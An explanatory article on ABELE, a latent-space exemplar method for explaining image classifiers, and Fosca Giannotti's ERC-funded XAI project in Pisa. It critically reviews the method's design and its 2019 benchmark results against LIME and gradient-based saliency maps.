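# ABELE and Fosca Giannotti's ERC XAI project

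## Black-box classifiers and the ERC XAI project

ABELE, short for Adversarial Black box Explainer generating Latent Exemplars, is a method for explaining individual decisions of an image classifier. Riccardo Guidotti, Anna Monreale, Stan Matwin and Dino Pedreschi introduced it in 2019. For a given picture, it generates similar synthetic pictures. The classifier puts some of these in the same class as the original and others in a different class. ABELE also uses the same-class pictures to compute a map of which areas matter to the decision. It became the image explainer of XAI (for "explainable AI"), a project that the computer scientist Fosca Giannotti led from Pisa with European Research Council (ERC) funding from 2019 to 2025.

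ABELE and the XAI project address the same problem. An image classifier takes in pixels and returns the name of a class without giving a reason. If it labels a scan as cancerous, a doctor cannot tell from the label whether the result was based on the tumour or on something in the background. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020) give this example in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, the open-access text of the 2019 conference paper that introduced ABELE. Researchers call such a classifier a black box because users can query it for its output, but its workings are hidden or too complex to understand. Deep neural networks are black boxes, as are random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

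The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, has made the matter more pressing by entitling people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that seriously affect them. Lawyers disagree about what this requires, as Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) note in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, the Pisa group's review of the field.

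The review reuses the scheme that Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) set out in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*. A global explanation describes a classifier's whole logic, for any input, while a local explanation covers one decision. A model-agnostic method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any type of classifier. A model-specific method uses the internals of one type, such as the gradients of a neural network. ABELE is local and model-agnostic.

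### Surrogates and saliency maps

Local, model-agnostic explainers usually rely on the assumption that the border between a classifier's classes, which may be very complicated overall, is likely to be simple close to any single input. So the explainer makes many variants of the input, called its neighbourhood, has the black box classify them, and trains a small readable model, called the local surrogate, to reproduce the answers.

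LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, is the best-known method of this kind. It divides an image into segments of adjoining pixels, covers random selections of segments with a neutral colour, and fits a linear model that predicts the black box's output from which segments are left visible. The linear model's weights give a saliency map, which shows how much each part of the image counts for or against the decision. Bodria and colleagues found that LIME, with its default settings, can treat the whole of a small image as a single segment.

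Pixel-attribution methods also end in a saliency map, but most of them look inside the network. The plain gradient method computes, for each pixel, how fast the score of the chosen class would change if the pixel's value changed slightly. Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the pixel's value, so a pixel with value zero scores zero however sensitive the network is to it. Integrated gradients fades the picture in from a baseline, usually a black or white image, and accumulates the gradients along the way. For pixel i of an image x, with baseline x′ and class score b, the result is

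(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂b(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Because of the first factor, black pixels get no credit when the baseline is black, even where their blackness matters. Epsilon-LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution to the next layer. Epsilon is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the class score falls.

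In the ABELE paper, Guidotti and colleagues describe all of these as tools for deep neural networks only. That is true of the methods that need gradients or weights, but it is less clear for occlusion, since covering a patch and reading the new score requires no access to the network's internals.

Saliency maps from different methods can contradict each other. Bodria and colleagues compared several on an ice hockey photograph from the class "puck". LIME marked the ice, two other methods marked the player's stick, another marked the fans, and another marked the player. Even when the maps roughly agree, a reader may learn little from them. For a small picture of a deer, several methods placed the evidence in the background but did not show what about the background mattered.

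In the ABELE paper, Guidotti and colleagues criticise how LIME and similar methods build the neighbourhood of images used to explain a classifier's decision. These methods ignore the relations between pixels. LIME, for example, switches segments on and off independently. They also train the surrogate on unrealistic images, such as a handwritten digit with a grey block over its middle, and a classifier's response to these may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones. Guidotti and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier variant of their own method, which filled the segments with pixels from other pictures. They argue only that these flaws may make explanations less reliable, and experiments are needed to show whether more realistic neighbourhoods do better.

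### Rules and counterfactual rules

Before ABELE, the Pisa group built LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations), which explains decisions about tabular data, such as loan applications, using rules where LIME uses weights. Guidotti, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) presented it in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*. LORE uses a genetic search to generate a neighbourhood of records, about half of which receive the same decision as the person concerned and half the opposite one. It then trains a decision tree on those records as the local surrogate and derives the explanation from the tree.

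Take one of the paper's examples: an applicant aged 22, who works as a clerk, has an income of 800 and is refused a loan. The path that the applicant's data follow down the tree gives the decision rule:

- age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income ≤ 900 → deny

Next LORE collects the paths that end in the opposite decision and counts, for each, how many conditions the applicant fails. There are four such paths in this tree. Two of them require an age above 25 together with either another job or a much higher income, so the applicant fails two conditions on each. On the remaining two the applicant fails only one, and LORE keeps these as counterfactual rules, which state what would have reversed the decision:

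- age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income > 900 → grant
- 17 < age ≤ 25, job = other → grant

An income just over 900 or a different kind of job would have been enough. The 2018 paper misprints the outcome of both counterfactual rules as "deny". Giannotti's (2023) lecture slides, *The social dimensions of human-centered AI*, use the same example with the outcomes corrected.

These rules describe the tree, which only imitates the bank's classifier. Across three datasets and three kinds of classifier, Guidotti and colleagues found that the tree and the black box agreed on the applicant's own record 96 per cent of the time. On hypothetical records built to satisfy a counterfactual rule, agreement averaged 59 per cent, so an applicant who followed LORE's advice could quite often be refused again. The simpler methods the team tried for generating a neighbourhood did worse, at 35 to 50 per cent.

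LORE's other weak point is stability. Bodria and colleagues later compared it with LIME and two other explainers by measuring how much explanations change between similar records, relative to the change in the input. LORE was the least stable in five of six tests. Lower scores are better, and on a German credit dataset LORE scored from 622 to 757, while LIME scored from about 2 to 26. LORE's fidelity, the share of neighbourhood records on which the surrogate agrees with the black box, was still high, at 0.98 or above for both boosted-tree classifiers tested.

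LORE could not be applied directly to images, as it was to tables, because a rule about the brightness of a single pixel means nothing to a person. The 2018 paper left images to future work, and the group then developed ABELE to handle them. ABELE runs a version of LORE on the latent space, the short list of numbers into which an autoencoder compresses an image, and turns the results back into pictures.

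### The XAI project

In *Justifying AI decision making*, published by CORDIS, the European Commission's portal for research results, Giannotti begins her case for the project with the story of a wealthy friend who applied for a credit card and got a very low limit. The bank teller could not explain why. The friend took the question all the way to the bank's executives and learned that an algorithm had lowered the credit score. A long investigation traced this to the bad credit of the previous owner of the friend's house.

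In response, Giannotti proposed a "local-to-global" framework. Researchers would develop a language of logic rules for explanations, infer a local explanation for each case by probing the black box around that case, and then merge many local explanations into a few simple global ones. The wider purpose was to protect human autonomy. In the project's final report, CORDIS's *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, the team argues that AI can support a decision only if users place "calibrated trust" in it, meaning trust based on a clear understanding of what the system can and cannot do. Giannotti was more combative in an interview with the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti, an Italian foundation, where she said that users should be able to contest a recommendation and should not trust the algorithm blindly.

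The ERC funded the proposal with Advanced Grant 834756, worth €2.5 million over five years, according to *ERC Advanced Grant to Fosca Giannotti*, an announcement by KDD Lab, the Pisa data-mining laboratory that Giannotti directed. The data sheet on Opendata, web and dolomites, a website that republishes EU open data, lists €1,265,750 for Italy's National Research Council (CNR), which coordinated the project at the start, €1,022,000 for the University of Pisa and €212,250 for the Scuola Normale Superiore, also in Pisa. Giannotti had moved to the Scuola Normale by early 2023, and CORDIS now lists the host institution's address as Pisa instead of Rome.

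The same data sheet dates the project from 1 October 2019 to 30 September 2024, while KDD Lab's *Science and technology for the eXplanation of AI decision making* puts the start one day earlier. The project ran a year longer than planned. Its final report covers the period to 30 September 2025, and ISTI-CNR, the CNR institute where Giannotti worked, likewise gives the duration as 72 months.

The team divided the work into five research activities:

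1. algorithms that infer local explanations and generalise them to global ones, and models that are transparent by design;
2. languages for expressing explanations as logic rules, with a statistical and causal interpretation;
3. a "watchdog" platform for sharing datasets and explanation algorithms;
4. case studies that involve the people who will use the explanations;
5. a framework for the ethical and legal side of explanation.

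The first two produced what the final report calls four explanation paradigms. The first is rule-based, with LORE as its main method. The team also built GLocalX, which merges LORE's local rules into a global set. The second, "explanation by example", applies LORE to latent spaces. The third, which started with Doctor XAI, uses medical ontologies (structured vocabularies of diseases and their relations) in explaining patient histories. In the fourth, which led to a method named ILLUME, the team looks for global explanations first. For the platform, the team released a public software library with tools for benchmarking explainers.

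In its CORDIS report, the team says the project produced about 150 publications (72 of them open access) and 14 doctoral theses, organised 26 workshops, and reached a scientific audience of more than 30,000 people. The team also claims that the project's work with legal and ethical experts helped establish explainability requirements for AI systems under the EU's AI Act. The report does not name a provision that the project shaped, so this claim is best read as the team's own view of its influence.

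Some of the case studies tested trust directly. The team reports that more than 200 health professionals took part in trials that measured how far people follow advice. One of these trials, which Giannotti and three colleagues published at the CHI conference in 2022, had 28 participants, according to Giannotti's slides. Each participant estimated a patient's risk of a heart attack, saw an AI system's suggestion with or without an explanation, and then gave a final estimate. On average, they moved further towards the suggestion when it came with an explanation, which is evidence of more trust. Calibrated trust is harder to show, because people would also have to resist the advice when it is wrong, and the average shift does not measure that. Giannotti's slides list both over-reliance and distrust as dangers.

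### Where ABELE fits

The ERC XAI project adopted ABELE, which originated elsewhere. Giannotti is not an author of the paper that introduced it. Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge four other EU-funded projects (SoBigData, Pro-Res, AI4EU and Track&Know) and Canadian funders of Matwin's work, but not the ERC grant. The dates may explain the grant's absence, since the paper is from a 2019 conference and the grant began only in October of that year.

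Even so, the ties were close. Guidotti worked at ISTI-CNR, Monreale and Pedreschi worked at the University of Pisa, and all three had written the LORE paper with Giannotti, who also coordinated the SoBigData consortium. In 2020, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues published a short version of the ABELE paper, *Explaining Image Classifiers Generating Exemplars and Counter-Exemplars from Latent Representations*. Its acknowledgements again omit the ERC grant, but this time the paper appears in the grant's publication list on CORDIS.

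In the final report, the team classifies ABELE as explanation by example, with ABELE as the version for images alongside a related method for time series. The grant's publication list also includes several papers that apply ABELE to photographs of skin lesions. Giannotti co-authored the ones from 2023 and 2024, but not those from 2021 and 2022.

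## How ABELE builds an explanation

ABELE takes an image x and a black box b that it can query without limit. It returns a set of exemplars, a set of counter-exemplars and a saliency map, working mostly on codes in the latent space. The steps below use an invented example, with invented numbers, in which the black box labels a handwritten digit "nine".

### Training the autoencoder

Before ABELE can explain anything, its user has to train an adversarial autoencoder (AAE) on the kind of images that the black box classifies. *Adversarial Autoencoders* (Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design, which has three neural networks. The encoder turns an image of n pixels into a code of k numbers, with k much smaller than n. The decoder turns a code into an image. The discriminator takes a code and estimates the probability that it came from the prior, a distribution chosen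 in advance, rather than from the encoder.

An ordinary autoencoder has only the encoder and the decoder. It learns to reproduce its training images, but nothing controls where their codes fall, so a code picked at random may lie in a gap between them and decode to a smudge. The AAE is meant to close the gaps by making the codes of all the training images together follow the prior p(z), for example a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. If q(z|x) is the distribution of codes that the encoder gives for an image x, and p_d(x) is the distribution of the training images, then the codes as a whole follow

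q(z) = ∫ q(z|x) p_d(x) dx

and training pushes q(z) towards p(z). It alternates between two phases on each small batch of images:

- In the reconstruction phase, the encoder and decoder adjust to reduce the difference between each image and its decoded copy.
- In the regularisation phase, the discriminator learns to separate codes drawn from the prior from codes that the encoder produced. The encoder then adjusts so that the discriminator scores its codes as draws from the prior.

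If the match is good, the decoder has learned to draw images from every region the prior covers, so a new code from the prior should decode to a plausible image. Makhzani and colleagues checked the match with two-number codes on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their codes filled the space without holes, while a variational autoencoder, an older design that pulls codes towards the prior with a penalty formula instead of a discriminator, left several patches empty. But small greyscale digits are an easy case, and the match may be worse on more varied pictures.

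Guidotti and colleagues encoded each MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, as four numbers. They used eight numbers for greyscale clothing images of the same size and 16 for colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. The AAE is trained without the black box, so its latent features are whatever helps to reconstruct the images, and the black box may rely on something else.

### Generating the neighbourhood

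In the example, the encoder turns the picture of the nine into the code z = (0.4, −0.2). ABELE next needs codes close to z, some of which decode to images in the same class and some to images in other classes. It could draw them at random, but in their experiments Guidotti and colleagues used LORE's genetic search. The search runs twice, each time maximising one of two fitness functions that Guidotti and colleagues defined in the LORE paper. Rewritten for codes, with h for a candidate code and h̃ for the image decoded from it, they are:

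same class: I[b(h̃) = b(x)] + (1 − d(z, h)) − I[h = z]

other class: I[b(h̃) ≠ b(x)] + (1 − d(z, h)) − I[h = z]

I[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. The first term rewards the desired class, the second rewards closeness to z, and the third penalises a plain copy of z. With ordinary straight-line distance, four codes from the example score as follows:

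| Code | Black box's label for the decoded image | Distance from z | Same-class fitness | Other-class fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, −0.2), which is z | nine | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| (0.5, −0.2) | nine | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| (0.0, −0.2) | seven | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | four | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Each search begins with copies of the starting point. In each generation, it selects the fittest candidates, swaps some values between pairs of them, and replaces other values at random. LORE does this for ten generations, with a crossover probability of 0.5 and a mutation probability of 0.2. On a German credit dataset, fitness had levelled off by the tenth generation. The other-class search also favours candidates close to the starting point, so they tend to gather just across the class border, where data is most useful for training the surrogate.

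These functions come from LORE and were designed for decisions with two outcomes. With ten digits, the other-class function gives the same reward for any different label, so the search may produce many sevens and fours but no eights. If ABELE shows no counter-exemplar from a class, that is therefore weak evidence that the class is far away.

ABELE then passes each code to the discriminator and rejects those that score below 0.5. Guidotti and colleagues describe this threshold as separating real exemplars from fake ones, and suggest raising it for reliability or lowering it for speed. But the discriminator scores codes and never sees an image. Under the training procedure of Makhzani and colleagues, the best possible discriminator outputs

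p(h) / (p(h) + q(h))

where p is the prior and q the distribution of encoded training images. If the AAE has matched the two perfectly, every code scores exactly 0.5. If it has left a hole, q is close to zero there and the score is close to 1, so the filter would let through codes that the decoder has never learned to draw. Real discriminators only approximate this formula. Still, the plausibility of ABELE's images probably depends much more on how well the AAE was trained than on the filter.

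Finally, ABELE decodes the remaining codes and runs the black box on the resulting images to label them. The explanation therefore depends on the decoder as well as the black box. If the decoder is poor at thin strokes, it might redraw the nine with a gap in its loop, and the black box might label the redrawn version a four. The codes around z would then carry the label "four", and ABELE would explain a decision that the black box never made about the original picture. The same could happen with a medical scan if the decoder leaves out a small detail that the classifier relies on. A user can catch the worst cases by decoding z itself and comparing the black box's label for the copy with its label for x. The ABELE paper does not include this check in its steps.

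### Reading rules from the tree

ABELE trains a decision tree on the codes, with the black box's labels as the answers to reproduce. Suppose that the example's tree has four paths:

- z₁ > 0.1, z₂ ≤ 0.3 → nine
- z₁ > 0.1, z₂ > 0.3 → four
- z₁ ≤ 0.1, z₂ ≤ 0.5 → seven
- z₁ ≤ 0.1, z₂ > 0.5 → four

The code (0.4, −0.2) follows the path to "nine", and that path becomes the decision rule. Like LORE, ABELE chooses counterfactual rules by counting the conditions on each path that the code fails. The code fails one condition on the path to "seven" and one on the path to "four" with z₁ > 0.1, so ABELE keeps both. It drops the last path, where the code fails two.

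The number of broken conditions does not measure how far the code has to move. To reach "seven", z₁ must fall by 0.3, and to reach "four", z₂ must rise by slightly more than 0.5. Each move counts as one broken condition, and would even if it were ten times longer.

The applicant in LORE's loan example can understand a rule such as "income > 900", but a rule such as "z₂ > 0.3" is uninformative because z₂ has no defined meaning. Raising z₂ might slant the digit, thicken its strokes and open its loop all at once. ABELE therefore uses the rules only to generate pictures and leaves them out of the explanation it returns. Guidotti and colleagues list the lack of causal or logical reasoning among the method's limitations.

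### Exemplars and counter-exemplars

ABELE produces an exemplar by drawing a new random code, checking that it satisfies the decision rule, passing it through the discriminator and decoding it. It produces counter-exemplars the same way, but with a counterfactual rule. In the example, the code (0.6, 0.1) satisfies the rule for "nine" and could yield an exemplar, while (−0.1, 0.2) satisfies the rule for "seven".

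At this point, the class of the new image is only the tree's prediction. The paper describes no second query to the black box, so an image presented as an exemplar could be one that the black box would label "four". LORE's tree and the black box often gave different labels to counterfactual records, so this is a real risk. Querying the black box once more for each image would remove it.

The rule also does not limit how far a code can be from z. The code (3, −4) satisfies the rule for "nine" just as (0.6, 0.1) does, although the tree learned from codes near z and may be wrong that far away. The rule alone does not guarantee that the exemplars resemble x, which depends on how ABELE draws the random codes.

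When the procedure works, the pictures can be informative. For one MNIST nine, Guidotti and colleagues obtained exemplars that looked very much like a four but kept the top of the loop closed. The black box classified a counter-exemplar with a gap in the loop as a four, and one with a thinner lower part as a seven. The team also generated intermediate pictures by decoding points along the straight line from z to a counter-exemplar's code. In the invented example, pictures decoded along the line from (0.4, −0.2) to (0.0, −0.2) would show the nine gradually turning into a seven. The tree's label changes at z₁ = 0.1, and querying the black box on each picture would show where the black box's label changes.

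The viewer still has to work out which visible change altered the label. A counter-exemplar may have both a gap in its loop and a shorter leg, and the label alone doesn't show which one was responsible.

### The saliency map

ABELE computes its saliency map by subtracting each exemplar from the original picture, pixel by pixel, and taking the median. For pixel i, with h̃ₑ running over the exemplars,

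s[i] = median (x[i] − h̃ₑ[i])

Here are two pixels from the example, with three exemplars and brightness running from 0 (black) to 255 (white):

| Pixel | Value in x | Values in the exemplars | Differences | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 190, 205, 60 | 10, −5, 140 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 180, 150, 0 | −180, −150, 0 | −150 |

Yellow marks areas that x shares with its exemplars, where the median is close to zero. Red marks areas present only in the exemplars, where the median is negative, and blue marks areas present only in x, where the median is positive. Pixel A is therefore yellow and pixel B is red.

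According to Guidotti and colleagues, yellow areas "must remain unchanged" for the picture to keep its label, while red and blue areas can change without affecting the decision. On the map of a nine, for instance, they call the yellow leg essential. They repeat this interpretation in the short version of 2020.

This does not follow from the formula, and one reason is that the median can hide exceptions. In the third exemplar, pixel A's brightness drops from 200 to 60. If the black box confirms that this exemplar is a nine, then the pixel has changed a great deal but the label has stayed the same.

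Even if pixel A were close to 200 in every exemplar, the map would not show whether the pixel matters to the black box b. The formula does not include b, which affects the map only through the choice of exemplars, by labelling the neighbourhood from which the tree learns its rules. A pixel may stay constant because changing it would change the class, or because the decoder never varies it. The corners of MNIST digits are black in nearly every training image, so the decoder will draw them black in exemplars and counter-exemplars alike, and the map will show them as yellow. They would be yellow whether the classifier ignores the corners or switches to "seven" whenever one is bright. Guidotti and colleagues set the background aside when they pick out essential areas, but the same ambiguity affects pixels inside the digit. Finding out whether a yellow area matters requires changing it and querying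 the black box again.

The reading of red and blue areas is also too strong. Pixel B is bright in two exemplars, but those exemplars differ from x in many other pixels, perhaps because the whole loop has moved. They are still labelled as nines with all these changes combined, but brightening pixel B alone could join two strokes and turn the nine into something else.

The map shows how x differs from a typical generated picture that the tree places in the same class. Guidotti and colleagues also describe it as highlighting areas that push the picture into another class, but the formula uses no counter-exemplars, so it contains no information about where another class would look different.

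### ILLUME and the attempt to make latent features readable

The XAI project later returned to the problem of unnamed latent features with ILLUME, which the team calls the project's "last step" in its final report on CORDIS. The team traces the idea to Francesco Bodria's doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Exploiting the Latent Space to improve Machine Learning models eXplainability* (2023), which Giannotti supervised at the Scuola Normale. Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, including Giannotti, presented the method in *Explanations Go Linear* (2025). They argue that surrogate explanations that rely on latent features, as ABELE's hidden rules do, are ineffective because those features are usually uninterpretable.

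ILLUME builds its codes from the input features in a way that people can trace. For each record x, a neural network outputs a table of weights W(x), and the code is

z = W(x) x

Each number in the code is a weighted sum of the original features, with weights specific to that record. ILLUME also trains this encoding on the black box's decisions, so that records with similar features and similar decisions lie close together. ABELE's autoencoder, by contrast, learns only from the images. ILLUME then fits one surrogate, a logistic regression or a decision tree, to all the codes and translates the surrogate's logic back into the original features.

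In another invented case, a loan applicant is 30 and has an income of 40 (in thousands), so z₁ = 0.02 × age + 0.01 × income = 1.0. If the tree's rule is "z₁ ≤ 1.2 → deny", ILLUME can restate it as 0.02 × age + 0.01 × income ≤ 1.2. To make this easier to read, it also gives a separate limit for each feature. The rule holds up to age 40 if income stays the same, and up to an income of 60 if age stays the same. These separate limits lose some information, since an applicant aged 40 with an income of 60 meets both but breaks the original rule, with z₁ = 1.4. The weights also change between records. Piaggesi and colleagues add a penalty during training to keep them similar for similar records, but the network that produces them is still opaque.

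ILLUME and LIME were compared on artificial classifiers whose true feature weights were known. With four features, ILLUME's weights had an average similarity of 0.59 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match, against 0.42 for LIME. With 16 features, neither method recovered the true weights well, and the scores fell to 0.18 for ILLUME and 0.10 for LIME.

ILLUME works only on tabular data, because it needs input features that already mean something to people. In January 2026 the European Research Council (2026) listed Giannotti among the winners of its Proof of Concept grants, which help researchers put earlier ERC results to use. Each grant is worth €150,000, according to UNICA (2026), a network of European universities. The new project, ILLUME-4-Science, held its opening event in Pisa on 21 May, according to the programme, Scuola Normale Superiore's *(X)AI4Science ERC PoC XAI Project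 Kick-off* (2026). The project's full title mentions only "high-dimensional tabular data", but according to its summary on CORDIS, the team plans to extend ILLUME to time series and images, as well as apply it to pharmacology and cancer research.

Extending ILLUME to images will be harder. The input features of an image are its pixels, so applying ILLUME directly would produce weights or rules for single pixels, the problem that led the group from LORE to ABELE. Piaggesi and colleagues mention "concept-based attributes" as a suitable kind of input, so a version for images could start from attributes such as the colour or border of a skin lesion. It would need a reliable way to extract these attributes from the image, and its explanations could cover only what the attributes capture.

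## The 2019 tests against LIME and pixel-based saliency methods

In the 2019 tests by Guidotti and colleagues, ABELE's saliency maps varied much less than LIME's between similar pictures, but plain gradient maps varied even less on two of the three datasets. LIME's surrogate was slightly more faithful to the neural networks, and ABELE did badly on one masking test. These results support a narrower claim than the one in their abstract, that ABELE "outperforms existing explainers in terms of fidelity, relevance, coherence, and stability".

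### Datasets, classifiers and autoencoders

The team used three standard collections of small pictures, each with ten classes. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags from the retailer Zalando, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of things such as aeroplanes, cars and birds. For each collection, the team trained two black boxes, a random forest and a neural network. The neural network had three layers and was small for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, while for CIFAR-10 the team used ResNet20, a deeper standard design.

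| Dataset | Random forest accuracy | Neural network accuracy | Latent features | Autoencoder error, training pictures | Autoencoder error, test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | .9692 | .9922 | 4 | 39.80 | 43.64 |
| Fashion-MNIST | .8654 | .9207 | 8 | 27.41 | 30.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | .4606 | .9216 | 16 | 20.26 | 45.12 |

The error is the root mean square difference between a picture's pixels and those of its decoded copy, apparently on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale.

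The team trained the black boxes on 50,000 or 60,000 pictures per dataset, leaving a test set of 10,000. They trained each autoencoder on 80 per cent of that test set and evaluated the explanations on the other 2,000 pictures. In the 2020 summary, Guidotti and colleagues describe a different split, with 80 per cent of each dataset used for the black boxes and 80 per cent of the remainder for the autoencoder.

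ABELE is weakest on CIFAR-10, where its autoencoder's error more than doubles on pictures outside the training set, compared with a rise of about a tenth on the other datasets. The autoencoder has probably memorised many of its 8,000 training pictures instead of learning to draw new ones, which is not surprising when it must represent 3,072 colour values with 16 numbers. A bad copy of a picture can lead ABELE to explain the wrong decision, and Guidotti and colleagues do not report how often the black boxes gave a copy the same label as its original. They also show no CIFAR-10 explanations, citing lack of space, so readers cannot judge them by eye.

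The random forest for CIFAR-10 misclassifies more than half of the images. An explainer can legitimately explain a wrong decision, but results for this forest are weak evidence about classifiers accurate enough to use.

### Fidelity

Fidelity is the surrogate's rate of agreement with the black box. With c for the surrogate, b for the black box, H for the latent codes in the neighbourhood and H̃ for the images decoded from them, the formula is

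fidelity(H, H̃) = accuracy(b(H̃), c(H))

Guidotti and colleagues computed fidelity for ABELE's decision tree and for LIME's linear model. ABELE scored higher on all three random forests, and LIME scored slightly higher on the neural networks. ABELE's scores varied much less from picture to picture and had no outliers.

The team concludes that ABELE's surrogate is more faithful, citing the statistical significance of these results. The paper does not name the significance test, and significance cannot reverse the neural-network result. A fairer summary is that ABELE was more consistent, but more faithful only to the forests.

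Even that comparison is loose, because each surrogate had a different task. ABELE's tree had to predict labels for decoded pictures, and LIME's linear model for pictures with segments covered up. A black box may respond more regularly to one kind of picture than to the other, which would raise fidelity without making the explanation better. The formula also uses the neighbourhood H on which ABELE trains its tree, and the paper mentions no held-out part. A large enough tree can score well on its training data by memorising it. Testing both surrogates on the same new pictures, close to the one being explained, would have avoided both problems.

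### Exemplars as a nearest-neighbour classifier

In the abstract, Guidotti and colleagues also call ABELE's explanations the most useful and interpretable. That is a claim about people, but they acknowledge that they could not run a human experiment. They used a one-nearest-neighbour classifier as a substitute, which gives a new picture the label of the most similar picture in a small reference set.

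ABELE's reference set consisted of n generated exemplars and counter-exemplars. For comparison, the team instead used n real pictures selected by one of two existing methods. K-medoids picks the most central picture of each cluster. MMD, named after the maximum mean discrepancy statistic, picks typical pictures (prototypes) and some that the prototypes represent badly (criticisms).

Accuracy was similar overall, but ABELE did best with one to four pictures, and MMD did better with more. Guidotti and colleagues write that the classifier gets "confused" as the number of ABELE's pictures grows.

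This may be because a good counter-exemplar lies just across the class border, such as a nine with a small gap in its loop that the black box labels "four". A nearest-neighbour classifier that uses this picture will mislabel real nines that resemble it as fours. Pictures typical of their class do well on the test, whereas ABELE is supposed to find pictures close to one particular input. The test is also weak evidence about explanation, since MMD and k-medoids don't use the black box at all, as Guidotti and colleagues point out.

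### Relevance under masking

The relevance test asks whether a saliency map marks the pixels that the black box needs. The team hid every pixel whose value on the map fell below a chosen percentile τ, painting it black, grey or white, and checked whether the label survived. If x_m is the masked version of picture x, then

relevance = (number of pictures with b(x_m) = b(x)) / (number of pictures)

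At τ = 70, for instance, only the top 30 per cent of pixels stay visible. Guidotti and colleagues raised τ from 0 to 100 and plotted the results for the neural networks:

- On CIFAR-10, ABELE kept the label most often with all three colours.
- On Fashion-MNIST, it was among the best with grey and white, and about level with the other methods with black.
- On MNIST, it was again among the best with grey and white, but its result with black was, in the team's words, "not good".

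In the 2020 summary, Guidotti and colleagues describe that last result as "in line with those of the competitors".

The masking rule also does not fit the team's reading of ABELE's map, where red areas have negative values, yellow areas are close to zero and blue areas are positive. As τ rises, the rule hides red first, then yellow, and keeps blue the longest. Yet according to Guidotti and colleagues, yellow areas must stay and blue areas can change freely. Unless the team converted the map before masking, which the paper does not mention, the test hid the supposedly essential areas before the unimportant ones. A high score would then be evidence against their reading of the colours.

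The same order of masking may explain why the fill colour made such a difference on MNIST. Red pixels are dark in x but bright in the exemplars, so painting them white makes the picture more like its exemplars, and the label is likely to stay the same. Painting them black hardly alters them, and as τ rises, the black starts to erase the yellow strokes of the digit. Gradient times input has an advantage with black fill instead, because it gives black pixels a score of zero and painting them black changes nothing. Guidotti and colleagues also attribute the differences partly to the fill colour and partly to the methods' different definitions of a saliency map.

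A more general objection to masking is that the relevance test relies on the same kind of unrealistic image that Guidotti and colleagues criticise in LIME. A label may change because masking removed an important pixel or simply because the masked image looks strange.

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, found this problem in the widely used insertion and deletion scores, which also replace pixels in order of importance. The altered pictures differ from those the network was trained on, which makes the ranking of methods less reliable. The study proposes using adversarial perturbations instead, which are small changes calculated to alter the network's output. It did not examine the ABELE paper's relevance score, but a ranking that changes with the replacement colour is a sign of the same problem.

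### Coherence and stability

The last two tests measure how much an explanation changes when the picture changes a little. For a picture x with saliency map s, Guidotti and colleagues compare it with nearby pictures xᵢ and their maps sᵢ, and take the largest ratio

‖sᵢ − s‖₂ / ‖xᵢ − x‖₂

where ‖…‖₂ is ordinary straight-line distance. This is a local Lipschitz estimate, and lower is better. For coherence, the nearby pictures are other real pictures with the same label from the black box. For stability, they are copies with "salt and pepper" noise, which turns random pixels white or black.

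These are the average coherence figures for the neural networks:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABELE | .575 | .451 | .380 |
| Plain gradient | .471 | .413 | .391 |
| Gradient times input | .542 | .492 | .740 |
| Epsilon-LRP | .542 | .492 | .740 |
| Integrated gradients | .532 | .561 | .789 |
| Occlusion | 1.08 | .904 | .734 |
| LIME | 1.919 | 1.618 | 1.475 |

Plain gradient comes first on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. ABELE comes first on MNIST by .011, which is small next to the standard deviation of .03 for both methods. ABELE is fifth of seven on CIFAR-10, where its autoencoder was weakest. The stability figures are similar, at .575, .455 and .380 for ABELE and .468, .415 and .393 for plain gradient.

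Epsilon-LRP and gradient times input have identical scores throughout the table, probably because they are effectively the same method here. When epsilon is negligible, the two are equivalent on networks that use the common ReLU neuron, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.

The paper's text does not match these numbers. Guidotti and colleagues name gradient times input and integrated gradients as the best performers and call ABELE comparable to them. But neither of those two methods comes first on any dataset, and on MNIST both score about twice as high as ABELE, where lower is better. The text therefore understates ABELE's performance on MNIST, and it does not credit the method that did best overall.

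In the 2020 summary, Guidotti and colleagues repeat the sentence about the best performers. Their table keeps only ABELE, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME. It omits the plain gradient column, so ABELE appears to lead on Fashion-MNIST as well as MNIST. The summary does refer readers to the 2019 paper for the complete results.

ABELE did much better than LIME across both tests and both kinds of black box, where LIME's ratio was between 2.1 and 4.6 times ABELE's. The widest gap was in coherence for the MNIST random forest, with 2.593 for LIME and .568 for ABELE. Some of ABELE's advantage may be due to LIME's settings. Guidotti and colleagues noticed that LIME's maps covered nearly the whole picture and suspected that the cause was how LIME had divided the images into segments. Bodria and colleagues later advised users to tune the segmentation for small pictures, and the ABELE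 paper does not mention any such tuning.

#### Whether the maps share a scale

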